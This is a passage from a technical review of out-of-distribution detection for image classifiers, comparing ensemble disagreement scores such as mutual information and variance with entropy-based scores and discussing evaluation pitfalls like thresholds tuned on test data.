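| 50% | 88.9% | 67.5% | 50% |
| 1 in 6 | 61.5% | 85.8% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 94.5% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 94.9% | 99.9% |

The AUROC is 0.675 in every row. The detector is more accurate than flagging nothing only when more than one image in nine is OOD. Test sets often have a far higher share of OOD images than that. Shafaei and colleagues used equal numbers of OOD and ID images, and *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) used one OOD image for every five ID images. That paper recommends AUPR when OOD images are infrequent, but AUPR depends on their share in the test set, which may be much higher than in real use.

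Accuracy also gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the alternative of weighting each kind of error by how bad it is and minimizing the total. With 1% OOD images, the detector avoids 40 misses but raises 495 false alarms, so it is worth using if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. This could easily be true in a hospital, where a false alarm might take up a minute of a doctor's time and a miss might lead to the wrong treatment.

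### Why a significant difference may not help

A statistical test of two means is used to judge whether the gap between them could plausibly be due to chance. The result depends on the number of images, because the uncertainty in each mean shrinks with the square root of that number, but adding images doesn't reduce the overlap between the two groups.

For example, suppose the scores of ID and OOD images follow bell curves of the same width, with means one tenth of a standard deviation apart. With 100 images in each group, the gap is only 0.7 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 10,000 in each group, the gap is 7 times its standard error, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests. The AUROC is 0.53 in both cases, so the larger test is convincing evidence that the detector is better than guessing, but only slightly.

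Hendrycks and Gimpel report that all their AUROC values differed from chance with high statistical significance. One of these was 0.61, for detecting words from weblogs, which falls in the range they label "poor" on a scale they call debatable.

The test also treats the network and the two datasets as fixed. A tiny p-value means that the gap would probably reappear if the same trained network were run on more images from the same two datasets. It does not show whether the gap would appear with another OOD set or another training run.

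### Thresholds tuned on the test images

Reporting detection accuracy requires choosing a threshold. Choosing the one that works best on the OOD test images is a form of data leakage, because information from the test images influences the detector. This inflates the result, since in real use nobody knows which unfamiliar images will arrive.

Shafaei and colleagues measured the problem using three datasets at a time. They tuned each detector to separate an ID set from one OOD set, then tested it on a different OOD set. As an extreme case, they trained a network to distinguish the ID images from those in the first OOD set. It was nearly perfect on new images from those two sets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on the third, where guessing gives 50%.

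They also tested MC dropout with seven passes and ensembles of five networks, using predictive entropy as the score, and judged neither reliable enough. MC dropout did better than the ensembles. ODIN, the best method on larger images, still averaged below 80%.

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found a similar drop in the performance of detectors fitted to OOD examples. One appeared to miss 5% of OOD images on an ImageNet benchmark, but missed 35% when the OOD images came from held-out data. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark, the miss rate rose from 26% to 80%.

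Shafaei and colleagues found that accuracy estimates were most inflated for the most adjustable methods, so estimates for disagreement scores should be less inflated. Tuning only the threshold leaves little room for overfitting. The risk grows if someone also uses the OOD results to choose the dropout rate, the number of ensemble members or when to stop training.

However, the choice of even one threshold can make a large difference. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two detectors trained on CIFAR-10: ODIN and SNGP, which has an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer. Neither uses an ensemble, but both have the same threshold problem. The researchers set the threshold in three ways. The first used the OOD test set itself and made the two error rates equal. The second used only ID images and allowed 5% false alarms. The third made the error rates equal on CIFAR-100, a separate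 OOD set.

| Detector and OOD set | Both error rates, tuned on the test set | OOD images missed at 5% false alarms | OOD images missed, tuned on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, TinyImageNet | 4.7% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| ODIN, SVHN | 18.5% | 50.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, TinyImageNet | 8.4% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| SNGP, SVHN | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

For ODIN on SVHN, tuning the threshold on the test set gives 81.5% accuracy if half the images are OOD, while setting it on ID images gives 72%. A threshold set on CIFAR-100 does as well as the tuned one, but it flags about 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images as OOD with ODIN and 16% with SNGP. A separate OOD set can therefore help with choosing a threshold, provided the user can accept the false alarms.

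Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also point out that two detectors with the same AUROC can differ in how quickly their errors grow when the threshold moves. They propose a measure called AUTC, the average of the areas under the curves of the two error rates plotted against the threshold. Lower values are better. They note that transforming the scores changes AUTC. For example, replacing every variance with its square root would change it but keep the images in the same order.

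### One OOD set and one training run

The same results show why one OOD set is weak evidence. SVHN was much harder than TinyImageNet for ODIN but easier for SNGP, so testing on only one of these sets could have made either detector look better, depending on the set chosen.

Detection results also vary between training runs. In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) trained networks on some of the MNIST digits and treated the others as OOD. They divided the digits in five ways, trained 100 networks for each division, and used the maximum softmax probability as the score. The AUROC differed between divisions, but it also varied considerably between networks trained on the same division.

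They then ran 1,000 such tests for each of several methods on datasets of colour images. To imitate a typical paper, they drew five results per method at random, recorded which method had the highest average, and repeated this 10,000 times. ODIN had the highest average most often, but two other methods also had a substantial chance of coming first. MC dropout usually did worse than these three, although the networks had dropout only before the last layer. Five or fewer tests were enough to show a significant difference in only six comparisons between two methods. In several other comparisons, even 1,000 tests were not enough.

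Small gains may be due to variation between runs. With five independent runs per method and as much variation as in the FashionMNIST experiment by Sale and colleagues, two averages would have to differ by about 0.025 to be significant at the 5% level.

Kirchheim and colleagues also tested networks trained on part of CIFAR-100 on other kinds of OOD images. House numbers were easier to detect than the classes left out of training, but random noise tended to be harder. An OOD set that looks easy to a person may therefore be difficult for a detector. Recent comparisons are often broader. For example, Hofman and colleagues average three runs and use two near and two far OOD sets.

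### Detection with very few false alarms

Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, argue that many real systems can tolerate false alarm rates of at most 1%, because users stop trusting a system that raises more. The full AUROC is a poor guide in this range, since 99% of the curve's width lies outside it. They use a partial AUC instead. If $A$ is the area under the curve up to a false alarm rate of 1%, the standardized score is

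$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{A - 0.00005}{0.01 - 0.00005}\right)$$

Random guessing gives an area of 0.00005 and a score of 0.5, while perfect detection gives an area of 0.01 and a score of 1. Doubling the score and subtracting 1 gives roughly the average share of OOD images caught over this range, so a score of 0.62 means about 24%. If the detector in the worked example flagged a random fifth of the high-variance images, it would have a 1% false alarm rate but catch only 8% of OOD images. It has an AUROC of 0.675 and a partial AUC score of 0.52.

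Everett and colleagues combined ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout. They trained five networks with dropout and ran each one ten times per image, which gave 50 members. They used mutual information as the score. The OOD images came from another dataset or were random noise. They compared this dropout ensemble with the maximum softmax probability and with a deep ensemble of five networks that had dropout switched off.

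They also tried a new form of adversarial training. For each training image $x$, it makes an altered copy

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x I(x)\big)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information. This changes each pixel slightly in the direction that should reduce disagreement. The training loss then has an extra term that pushes disagreement up on the altered copy:

$$5\left(\frac{I(x') - I(x)}{\log K} - \frac{\varepsilon}{0.02}\right)^2$$

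Here $K$ is the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 0.02. The further the copy is from the original, the more the members should disagree. With ten classes, the target for the largest change is an increase of 2.30 nats, the maximum possible. Training uses no OOD images.

The partial AUC scores were:

| Training images | OOD images | Softmax | Deep ensemble | Dropout ensemble | With new training |
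|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST | Noise | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| SVHN | Noise | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
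| ImageNet, 200 classes | Adaptiope | 0.51 | – | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Noise | 0.62 | – | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Softmax and the deep ensemble often performed close to chance, even on random noise. The results in the table are more mixed than those in the abstract, which describes the new training as raising performance from near-random to at least 0.75. The dropout ensemble was already very good on FashionMNIST. The new training made detection worse on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and it reached only 0.58 on ImageNet against Adaptiope, another collection of images.

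The high scores with dropout also need checking. Everett and colleagues built the deep ensemble in the table from networks given ordinary adversarial training. When they left dropout on in the same networks, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.99 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.53 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 against noise. They suspect that five networks alone approximate the posterior too crudely. Another possible cause is batch normalization. People often leave dropout on by putting the whole network into training mode, which also makes batch normalization use the statistics of the test batch. Van Amersfoort and colleagues warned about this accidental shortcut. The largest jumps all came from ResNet-18 networks, which include batch normalization. If this is the cause, the comparison on MNIST, which used a small custom network, is more trustworthy. There the new training still raised the score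 from 0.62 to 0.92.

With the new training, the five networks can't train independently, because the altered copies depend on all of them, and the ImageNet ensemble took 39 GPU-hours instead of 14. Classification accuracy fell by 5% on CIFAR-10, 7% on ImageNet, and no more than 2% on the other datasets.

Everett and colleagues also altered OOD images to reduce disagreement, as an attacker might. On MNIST against FashionMNIST, the ordinary dropout ensemble fell to 0.50, while the one with the new training scored 0.91. The new training had used the same kind of attack, so this result does not show how well the ensemble would perform against a stronger one.

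### Fixing the false alarm rate in advance

*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, a 2026 study of surveillance video, illustrates how many false alarms an apparently good detector can raise. With thresholds set to catch 90% of unusual frames, the median was about 26,400 false alarms an hour, even when the test and calibration videos came from the same dataset. An hour of video at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames.

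A user can at least choose the false alarm rate beforehand. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that this requires only ID images, while weighing false alarms against misses also requires OOD images. The simplest way is to score, say, 1,000 ID images not used in training and set the threshold at the 50th highest score. This gives a false alarm rate of about 5%, though the true rate could be higher by chance.

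*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a stricter threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. With 1,000 ID images, a limit of 5% and a probability of 90%, the threshold is about the 41st highest score. The guarantee holds only if new ID images come from the same source as those 1,000, and it does not limit how many OOD images the detector misses.

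*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) suggests using misclassified ID images in place of OOD images when setting the threshold. In most of its tests, this made detection somewhat worse but still acceptable. It may work less well for disagreement scores, because an ensemble can misclassify an ambiguous image of a shirt without much disagreement.

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) notes that thresholds that accept 95% of ID images also accept between 60% and 96% of OOD images on OpenOOD, a public benchmark. The paper calls these accepted OOD images false positives. It proposes asking people to label some of the images that arrive after deployment, and adjusting the threshold as the labels show which OOD images are being accepted.

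## Does the disagreement do the detecting, or the averaged prediction?

An ensemble might detect OOD images better than a single network for two reasons. Its members may disagree more on unfamiliar images, which would make disagreement itself a useful signal. Or averaging their predictions may make ordinary measures of uncertainty more reliable. If the second explanation is right, a score based only on disagreement discards the averaged prediction, which is the most useful part of the ensemble's output.

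Predictive entropy is the sum of the members' average entropy and the mutual information, and only the mutual information measures disagreement, so researchers can test the two parts separately. If the average entropy detects OOD images better than one network's entropy, the gain comes from averaging. If predictive entropy does better still, disagreement also helps. Scoring images by mutual information alone shows how well disagreement detects them by itself. Researchers can compute all these scores from the same members, which removes the differences in network design and training that made the FashionMNIST studies hard to compare.

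Four invented images show how the scores can conflict. The values are in nats, for an ensemble trained on clothes:

| Image | Members' average entropy | Mutual information | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear coat | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| A garment between shirt and coat | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A 7 that members confidently assign to different classes | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A 7 that leaves every member unsure | 1.50 | 0.02 | 1.52 |

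Predictive entropy ranks the ambiguous garment above the first 7, so any threshold that flags that 7 also wrongly flags the garment. Mutual information ranks the first 7 highest but gives the second 7 the same score as the ambiguous garment. Which score works better depends on how many ID images are ambiguous and on whether members tend to be confident or unsure on OOD images.

### Digits that could be either of two numbers

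The argument for disagreement starts with ambiguous in-distribution images, which raise the entropy of the averaged prediction but should not raise disagreement. This follows from Smith and Gal's reading of mutual information, because learning such an image's label would reveal little about the network's weights.

Common test datasets contain few ambiguous images, which may make entropy look like a better OOD detector than it is. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, therefore built Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary MNIST digits with ambiguous ones. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, describes how the ambiguous digits are made. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short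 codes and rebuilds them, blends the codes of two digits and decodes the result into a new image. A blend of a 4 and a 9, for example, can look like either digit. Both ordinary and ambiguous digits are ID because the training data includes them. The OOD images come from FashionMNIST.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on this mixture. The entropy of its predictions separated clean digits from ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.90, but separated the whole mixture from clothes with only 0.84. Entropy was high for some clothes and low for others, and overlapped heavily with that of the ambiguous digits.

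This result shows a weakness of entropy, but not that disagreement does better, because the test used only single networks. The evidence about ensembles comes from active learning, a different task in which a program repeatedly chooses which images a person should label next. Ambiguous images are a poor choice because their labels teach the network little. Mukhoti and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-18s and chose the images with either the highest predictive entropy or the highest mutual information.

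When all the available images were clean, the choice of score made little difference to the ensemble. It reached 90% accuracy with 195 labelled images using mutual information and 210 using predictive entropy, while a single network choosing by entropy needed 270. The researchers then had the models choose from a pool of 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The ensemble picked a much larger share of ambiguous digits with predictive entropy than with mutual information, and the gap widened as the training set grew. The single network's accuracy never rose above 58% when it chose from this pool.

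Mutual information avoided ambiguous images, as the argument implies. But every image in this test was a digit, and few real collections have 60 ambiguous images for each clear one. The researchers had also used an ensemble's mutual information to filter out badly formed images when they made the ambiguous digits. This may have removed some images on which networks disagree, making the test easier for mutual information.

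### Does ambiguity really leave disagreement unchanged?

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, tested this assumption by replacing 10% to 50% of the training labels with random ones, which raises aleatoric uncertainty without changing the images. They then measured how much mutual information changed for each 1% rise in the members' average entropy.

For a Bayesian neural network trained on FashionMNIST, disagreement, measured by mutual information, changed by at most 0.023% for each 1% rise in average entropy. With MC dropout, the change averaged about 0.1%. It was much larger, between 0.74% and 1.83%, when a network pretrained on other images was frozen and only a Bayesian final part was trained on CIFAR-10.

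Random labels are only a rough stand-in for ambiguous images, because they affect clear and unclear images alike. Still, the experiment suggests that disagreement can reflect a good deal of aleatoric uncertainty when most of the network is shared. Toure and Stephens cite a similar finding for deep ensembles, in which pretrained members separated the two kinds of uncertainty less well than members trained from scratch.

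### A density fitted to one network's features

Mukhoti and colleagues propose a method that needs neither an ensemble nor dropout, called deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU). It looks at the features that one trained network computes for an image and asks how common such features are among the training images. The procedure is:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way.
2. Run the training images through it once and record the features $z$ from its last convolutional layer.
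3. For each class $c$, compute the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of those features, which define a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
4. Score a new image by the density of its features under all the classes together:

$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$. A low density means the image is probably OOD. If the density is high, the network's ordinary entropy shows whether the image is ambiguous. An ambiguous 4 or 9 should have a high density, because the training set contains many digits like it.

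DDU separates the two kinds of uncertainty that DUQ mixes, but it is also vulnerable to feature collapse. To prevent this, the distance between two images' features should stay roughly in proportion to the distance between the images themselves:

$$K_1 \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert \;\le\; K_2 \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

The lower limit stops the network from representing different images as nearly the same, and the upper limit stops small changes in an image from having large effects. Mukhoti and colleagues encourage the lower limit with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and the upper limit with spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input.

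For separating Dirty-MNIST from FashionMNIST, the density from a ResNet-18 with both features reached an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.84 for the same network's entropy. The density from LeNet, a small network with neither feature, reached 0.81. LeNet and ResNet-18 differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the two features contributed.

The researchers also argue that a single network's entropy cannot measure epistemic uncertainty. If two images have the same predictive entropy but one has higher mutual information, the ensemble members' average entropy must be lower on that image. At least one member therefore has lower entropy on the image with higher epistemic uncertainty. The argument is sound, but it covers only images with equal predictive entropy. If OOD images usually have both higher average entropy and higher mutual information than ID images, a single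 network's entropy can still detect them.

The CIFAR-10 results fit that possibility. These are AUROCs for Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks, with two OOD sets:

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 0.930 | 0.881 |
| Ensemble of 5, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.914 |
| Ensemble of 5, mutual information | 0.976 | 0.914 |
| One network, feature density | 0.979 | 0.918 |

The ensemble clearly beat a single network, but its two scores were nearly tied. Disagreement alone was therefore enough for good detection on CIFAR-10, where few images are ambiguous. The results do not include the members' average entropy, which might have done just as well. The two scores were also nearly tied in most comparisons for Raina and Schmah's variational networks, which were trained on digits.

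### Which measure of disagreement works best?

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared three measures of disagreement. They define epistemic uncertainty as the amount by which the expected loss would fall if someone revealed the true class probabilities. The choice of loss determines the measure:

- Log loss gives mutual information.
- Brier loss, the squared error of the probabilities, gives the summed variance.
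- Zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top class is right, gives a measure of disagreement about the top class.

The last of these starts with the class that has the highest averaged probability. It subtracts the probability each member gives that class from the member's own highest probability, then averages the differences. Suppose three members give "shirt" 0.9 and "coat" 0.1, while two give "shirt" 0.2 and "coat" 0.8. The average favours "shirt", so the first three members contribute 0 and the other two contribute 0.6 each, for a score of 0.24. If all five members preferred "shirt", the score would be 0 even if their probabilities for it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99.

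They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and averaged the AUROC over three runs:

| Members | OOD images | Mutual information | Summed variance | Zero-one measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Deep ensemble | Places365 | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| Deep ensemble | SVHN | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| MC dropout | CIFAR-100 | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| MC dropout | Places365 | 0.837 | 0.828 | 0.714 |
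| MC dropout | SVHN | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |

Mutual information ranked first every time, including with a third method, the Laplace approximation, which draws members from a bell-shaped distribution around one network's trained weights. Mutual information led variance by only 0.004 to 0.013. Replacing MC dropout with an ensemble made a larger difference. The zero-one measure did much worse, probably because it ignores the members' confidence and so gives zero to every image they all assign to the same class.

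The comparison includes only measures of disagreement, so it does not show that mutual information detects OOD images better than entropy does. Hofman and colleagues also warn that the ranking may depend on the kind of OOD image. More broadly, they argue that different tasks need different measures. The zero-one measure, the worst of the three for detection, was the best for active learning.

### Several scores from one set of members

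Toure and Stephens come closer to testing disagreement against the averaged prediction. They trained a Bayesian neural network on FashionMNIST, drew 50 sets of weights, and used KMNIST's Japanese characters as OOD images. They averaged the results over five runs:

| Score | AUROC | Mean score on OOD images divided by mean on ID images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.665 | 2.07 |
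| Summed variance | 0.710 | 5.92 |
| Mutual information | 0.724 | 5.92 |
| Sum of per-class scores | 0.735 | 6.43 |

The per-class score is the variance of a class's predicted probability divided by twice its mean. Summing the scores over all classes gives the closer approximation to mutual information described earlier. Keeping them separate shows which classes the predictions disagree on. On the Japanese characters, the score for "bag" alone gave an AUROC of 0.68, and the score for "ankle boot" alone gave 0.54.

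Variance is small for any class with a low mean probability, however strongly the members disagree, and dividing by the mean corrects for this. A class with mean probability $\bar p_k$ can have a variance of at most $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$, which is about 0.01 at a mean of 1%. The per-class score can still reach almost 0.5 at that mean.

The approximation seems to beat mutual information itself because it exaggerates lopsided disagreement. If one pass in 50 gives "bag" a probability of 0.5 and the others give it 0, the exact contribution to mutual information is 0.04 nats, but the approximation's per-class score is about 0.25. Toure and Stephens found more of this lopsidedness on OOD images, so the error happened to help detection. The error could be a problem with many classes. On CIFAR-100, the approximation exceeded mutual information by 17% for a Bayesian network and 89% for MC dropout,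 but Toure and Stephens did not test OOD detection there.

All three disagreement scores beat the maximum softmax probability. This favours disagreement, but the comparison leaves out predictive entropy, which often does a little better than the maximum probability. The network was also a weak detector. Sale and colleagues' ensemble of convolutional networks reached 0.969 with mutual information on the same pair of datasets, so the network and training method mattered far more than the score.

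A second test used hospital records instead of images, with adults in intensive care as ID and newborns as OOD. Of the three disagreement scores, variance had the largest ratio between its ID and OOD means, 1.71, but the lowest AUROC, 0.778 compared with 0.802 for mutual information. A larger gap between the means can therefore accompany worse detection. With a deep ensemble, the three scores had almost identical AUROCs, between 0.750 and 0.753.

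Toure and Stephens compared mutual information with predictive entropy on the same members in another task, grading eye disease from photographs. After setting aside the 20% of images with the highest scores, the system wrongly graded 34% of the remaining serious cases as safe when it used mutual information and 40% when it used entropy. The images were of familiar kinds, so the result concerns classification errors rather than OOD detection.

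### Where mutual information did worse than one network

The strongest evidence against disagreement scores comes from Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five ResNet-50s on 200 of the ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD sets, ranging from similar ImageNet classes to medical images and noise. They calculated all the relevant scores from the same five networks. The table gives FPR95 in percent, so lower is better:

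| OOD images | One network, entropy | Members' average entropy | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 (similar classes) | 82.3 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 84.2 |
| Caltech-45 (other objects) | 64.0 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 79.4 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 70.8 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 59.2 | 52.3 | 57.2 | 90.1 |
| Mean of all nine sets | 62.1 | 57.5 | 58.0 | 78.8 |

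Xia and Bouganis do not state which group counts as positive, so the 90.1% could be the share of OOD images accepted or the share of ID images flagged. Either would make the detector nearly useless at that threshold. Mutual information was about 31 percentage points worse than the entropy of one network on iNaturalist, and they report gaps of 30 to 40 points on some sets. Mutual information does less badly by AUROC, averaging 0.835 compared with 0.860 for one network.

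In this experiment, almost all of the gain in detection came from averaging. Averaging the members' entropies, which uses no disagreement, improved on a single network by 4.6 points. Adding disagreement to get predictive entropy raised the average AUROC from 0.881 to 0.882 but made the average FPR95 slightly worse.

The explanation is that the OOD images mostly resembled the second 7 in the opening example. Each member spread its probability over many classes, which left little room for disagreement. Predictive entropy can't exceed $\log K$ for $K$ classes, so

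$$I \le \log K - \text{members' average entropy}$$

With 200 classes, $\log K$ is 5.3 nats, so if the members' average entropy is 4.8, mutual information can be at most 0.5. Even when this limit leaves room for a high score, members must be fairly confident in different answers to produce one. The case for disagreement assumes that they are. Mukhoti and colleagues, following Smith and Gal, expect each member to extrapolate in an arbitrary direction on OOD images with little uncertainty, but at ImageNet scale members mostly did not behave this way.

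The exception, ImageNet-O, supports this explanation. Its makers chose OOD images that a trained ResNet classified confidently. Mutual information did best on that set, probably because the members were confident enough to disagree.

Xia and Bouganis also plotted mutual information for images with the same average entropy. Mutual information was similar on ID and OOD images, so it added little information beyond average entropy. It was slightly higher for Textures, a set of surface patterns, and predictive entropy beat average entropy on that set.

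### An ensemble of detectors

If disagreement isn't the signal, why does the ensemble still beat one network? Xia and Bouganis suggest treating each member as a separate OOD detector. The members make mistakes on different images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes. To show this, they convert each member's score into a probability that the image is OOD. For any image, the log loss of the averaged probability is no higher than the members' average loss:

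$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m P_m\Big) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log P_m$$

where $P_m$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to the correct answer, ID or OOD. If two members give an OOD image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being OOD, their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, with an average of 0.65. The averaged probability is 0.6, which has a loss of 0.51. The inequality compares the ensemble with its average member and concerns log loss, so it doesn't guarantee a better AUROC or FPR95.

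Differences between members therefore still help, but by cancelling errors rather than by serving as a score. If this is right, averaging should also improve other scores that work on a single network. Xia and Bouganis tried energy, $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which keeps the overall level of the logits that softmax discards. Its average FPR95 fell from 47.7% for one network to 43.4% for the averaged ensemble, the best result in their comparison.

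### Can one larger network replace the ensemble?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) studied summed variance in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They trained ensembles of five networks, using ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Variance was higher on OOD images, as earlier work had found. But the difference nearly disappeared when they compared only images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, measured for each member as $1-\sum_k p_k^2$. In every case, the remaining difference was at most a few percentage points, not statistically significant, or both.

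Abe and colleagues' result means that variance rose on OOD images because individual members became less certain. At a given level of individual uncertainty, the members disagreed about as much on ID images as on OOD images. In contrast, a Gaussian process fitted to a small artificial dataset had much higher epistemic variance outside the range of its training data, even after a similar adjustment. The researchers therefore advise caution in reading an ensemble's variance as epistemic uncertainty.

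They also point out that variance measures how much averaging improves the Brier score, which is a prediction's squared distance from the correct answer, summed over classes. For any image, the members' average Brier score minus the Brier score of their averaged prediction is exactly the variance of their predictions, summed over classes. Suppose there are two classes, and two members give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The averaged prediction gives the correct class 0.7 and scores 0.18. The difference of 0.08 equals the summed variance. The two explanations for an ensemble's success are therefore closely linked, since more disagreement means a larger gain from averaging.

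A single larger network can produce nearly the same gain as an ensemble. An ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single WideResNet-18-4 had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a new set of images collected in the same way. They also improved on one ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a dependable way to improve predictions, because training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

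The study's OOD images all belonged to classes the networks had learned. Some came from a different collection, and others had added blur or noise. The study mainly measured the quality of the predictions on these images, so it doesn't show whether one large network could replace an ensemble for detecting unfamiliar classes, such as a handwritten 7 given to networks trained on clothes. Holding average uncertainty fixed is also a strict test of disagreement. If an unfamiliar image raises both individual uncertainty and disagreement, disagreement can still detect it, although it may add nothing to the simpler score.

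### When to use which score

Mutual information works better when members are confident about OOD images but choose different classes, as on ImageNet-O. It should also help when many ID images are ambiguous, if the members separate the two kinds of uncertainty well. The evidence for this second case is indirect, because it comes mainly from active learning. A direct test would train an ensemble on Dirty-MNIST and compare both scores on FashionMNIST images.

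Entropy is a better choice than mutual information when OOD images leave each member unsure, as most of the ImageNet-scale sets did. In most of these cases, the members' average entropy is at least as good as predictive entropy. The large number of classes may partly explain this, since it gives each member more ways to spread its probability, but the ImageNet images were also larger and more varied than the CIFAR-10 ones. On CIFAR-10, mutual information and predictive entropy were tied, so either is a reasonable choice.

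Of the two main disagreement scores, mutual information has usually had a higher AUROC than summed variance, but only by around 0.01, and variance is simpler.

All these scores come from the same table of probabilities, so computing several of them takes little extra computation. A user can check how the scores will behave on ID images by looking at the familiar images with the highest predictive entropy. If most are ambiguous and their mutual information is low, a disagreement score would avoid many false alarms. Performance on OOD images is harder to check in advance because it depends on whether those images will make the members confident or unsure.

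## When do the members agree on an image they should not recognise?

A disagreement score misses an OOD image whenever the members give it nearly the same probabilities. Sometimes their agreement is reasonable, as when every network classifies a letter I as a 1. But members can also agree about an image that looks nothing like the class they predict. Li and colleagues argue that scores computed from a classifier's predictions can't rule this out, however good the classifier is.

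### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns what separates cats from dogs, but it doesn't have to learn what separates both animals from everything else. Its uncertainty is therefore about which of the two labels fits, while OOD detection depends on whether the image comes from the same source as the training images. Li and colleagues give the example of an airplane. If the image contains features that distinguish cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with confidence, even though the airplane resembles neither animal.

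They apply this argument to ensembles as well, but it may not hold for every ensemble. Suppose five networks all recognise cats by their pointed ears, and an airplane's tail fin activates the same units as an ear. Each network's logit for "cat" might then be 5 to 7 higher than its logit for "dog". All five would give "cat" a probability between 0.993 and 0.999, and the summed variance would be below 0.00002, so the detector would accept the airplane.

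Now suppose that three networks rely on the ears, each with a gap of 5. The other two recognise dogs by their long snouts and respond to the airplane's nose with a gap of 5 in favour of "dog". The first three networks give "cat" a probability of 0.993, and the other two give it 0.007. The summed variance is 0.47, close to the highest possible value for two classes, and the detector flags the airplane.

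Two ensembles could classify cats and dogs equally well but differ in how much their members disagree about an airplane. That disagreement depends on whether the members happened to learn different cues, which ordinary training does not require. Fort and colleagues found that separately trained networks differ in their predictions, but networks with the same design and training images may still all learn the easiest cue. The risk is probably greater for MC dropout, whose passes share one set of weights. People can also deliberately alter images to get low disagreement scores.

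Uncertainty about the label can also be high for familiar images, which can make them look OOD. Many ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label because they show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues used these photographs as the ID images and tried to separate them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the standard 1,000. Scores based on the logits of single networks reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. This is less of a problem for disagreement scores, which should stay low when every member splits its probability between the same two labels. Confident agreement on unfamiliar images is more serious, because it makes disagreement and predictive entropy both low.

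### Dogs with the features of cats

Li and colleagues tested the idea with a ResNet-18 trained on just three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. They then gave it dogs, and scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class:

$$d(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

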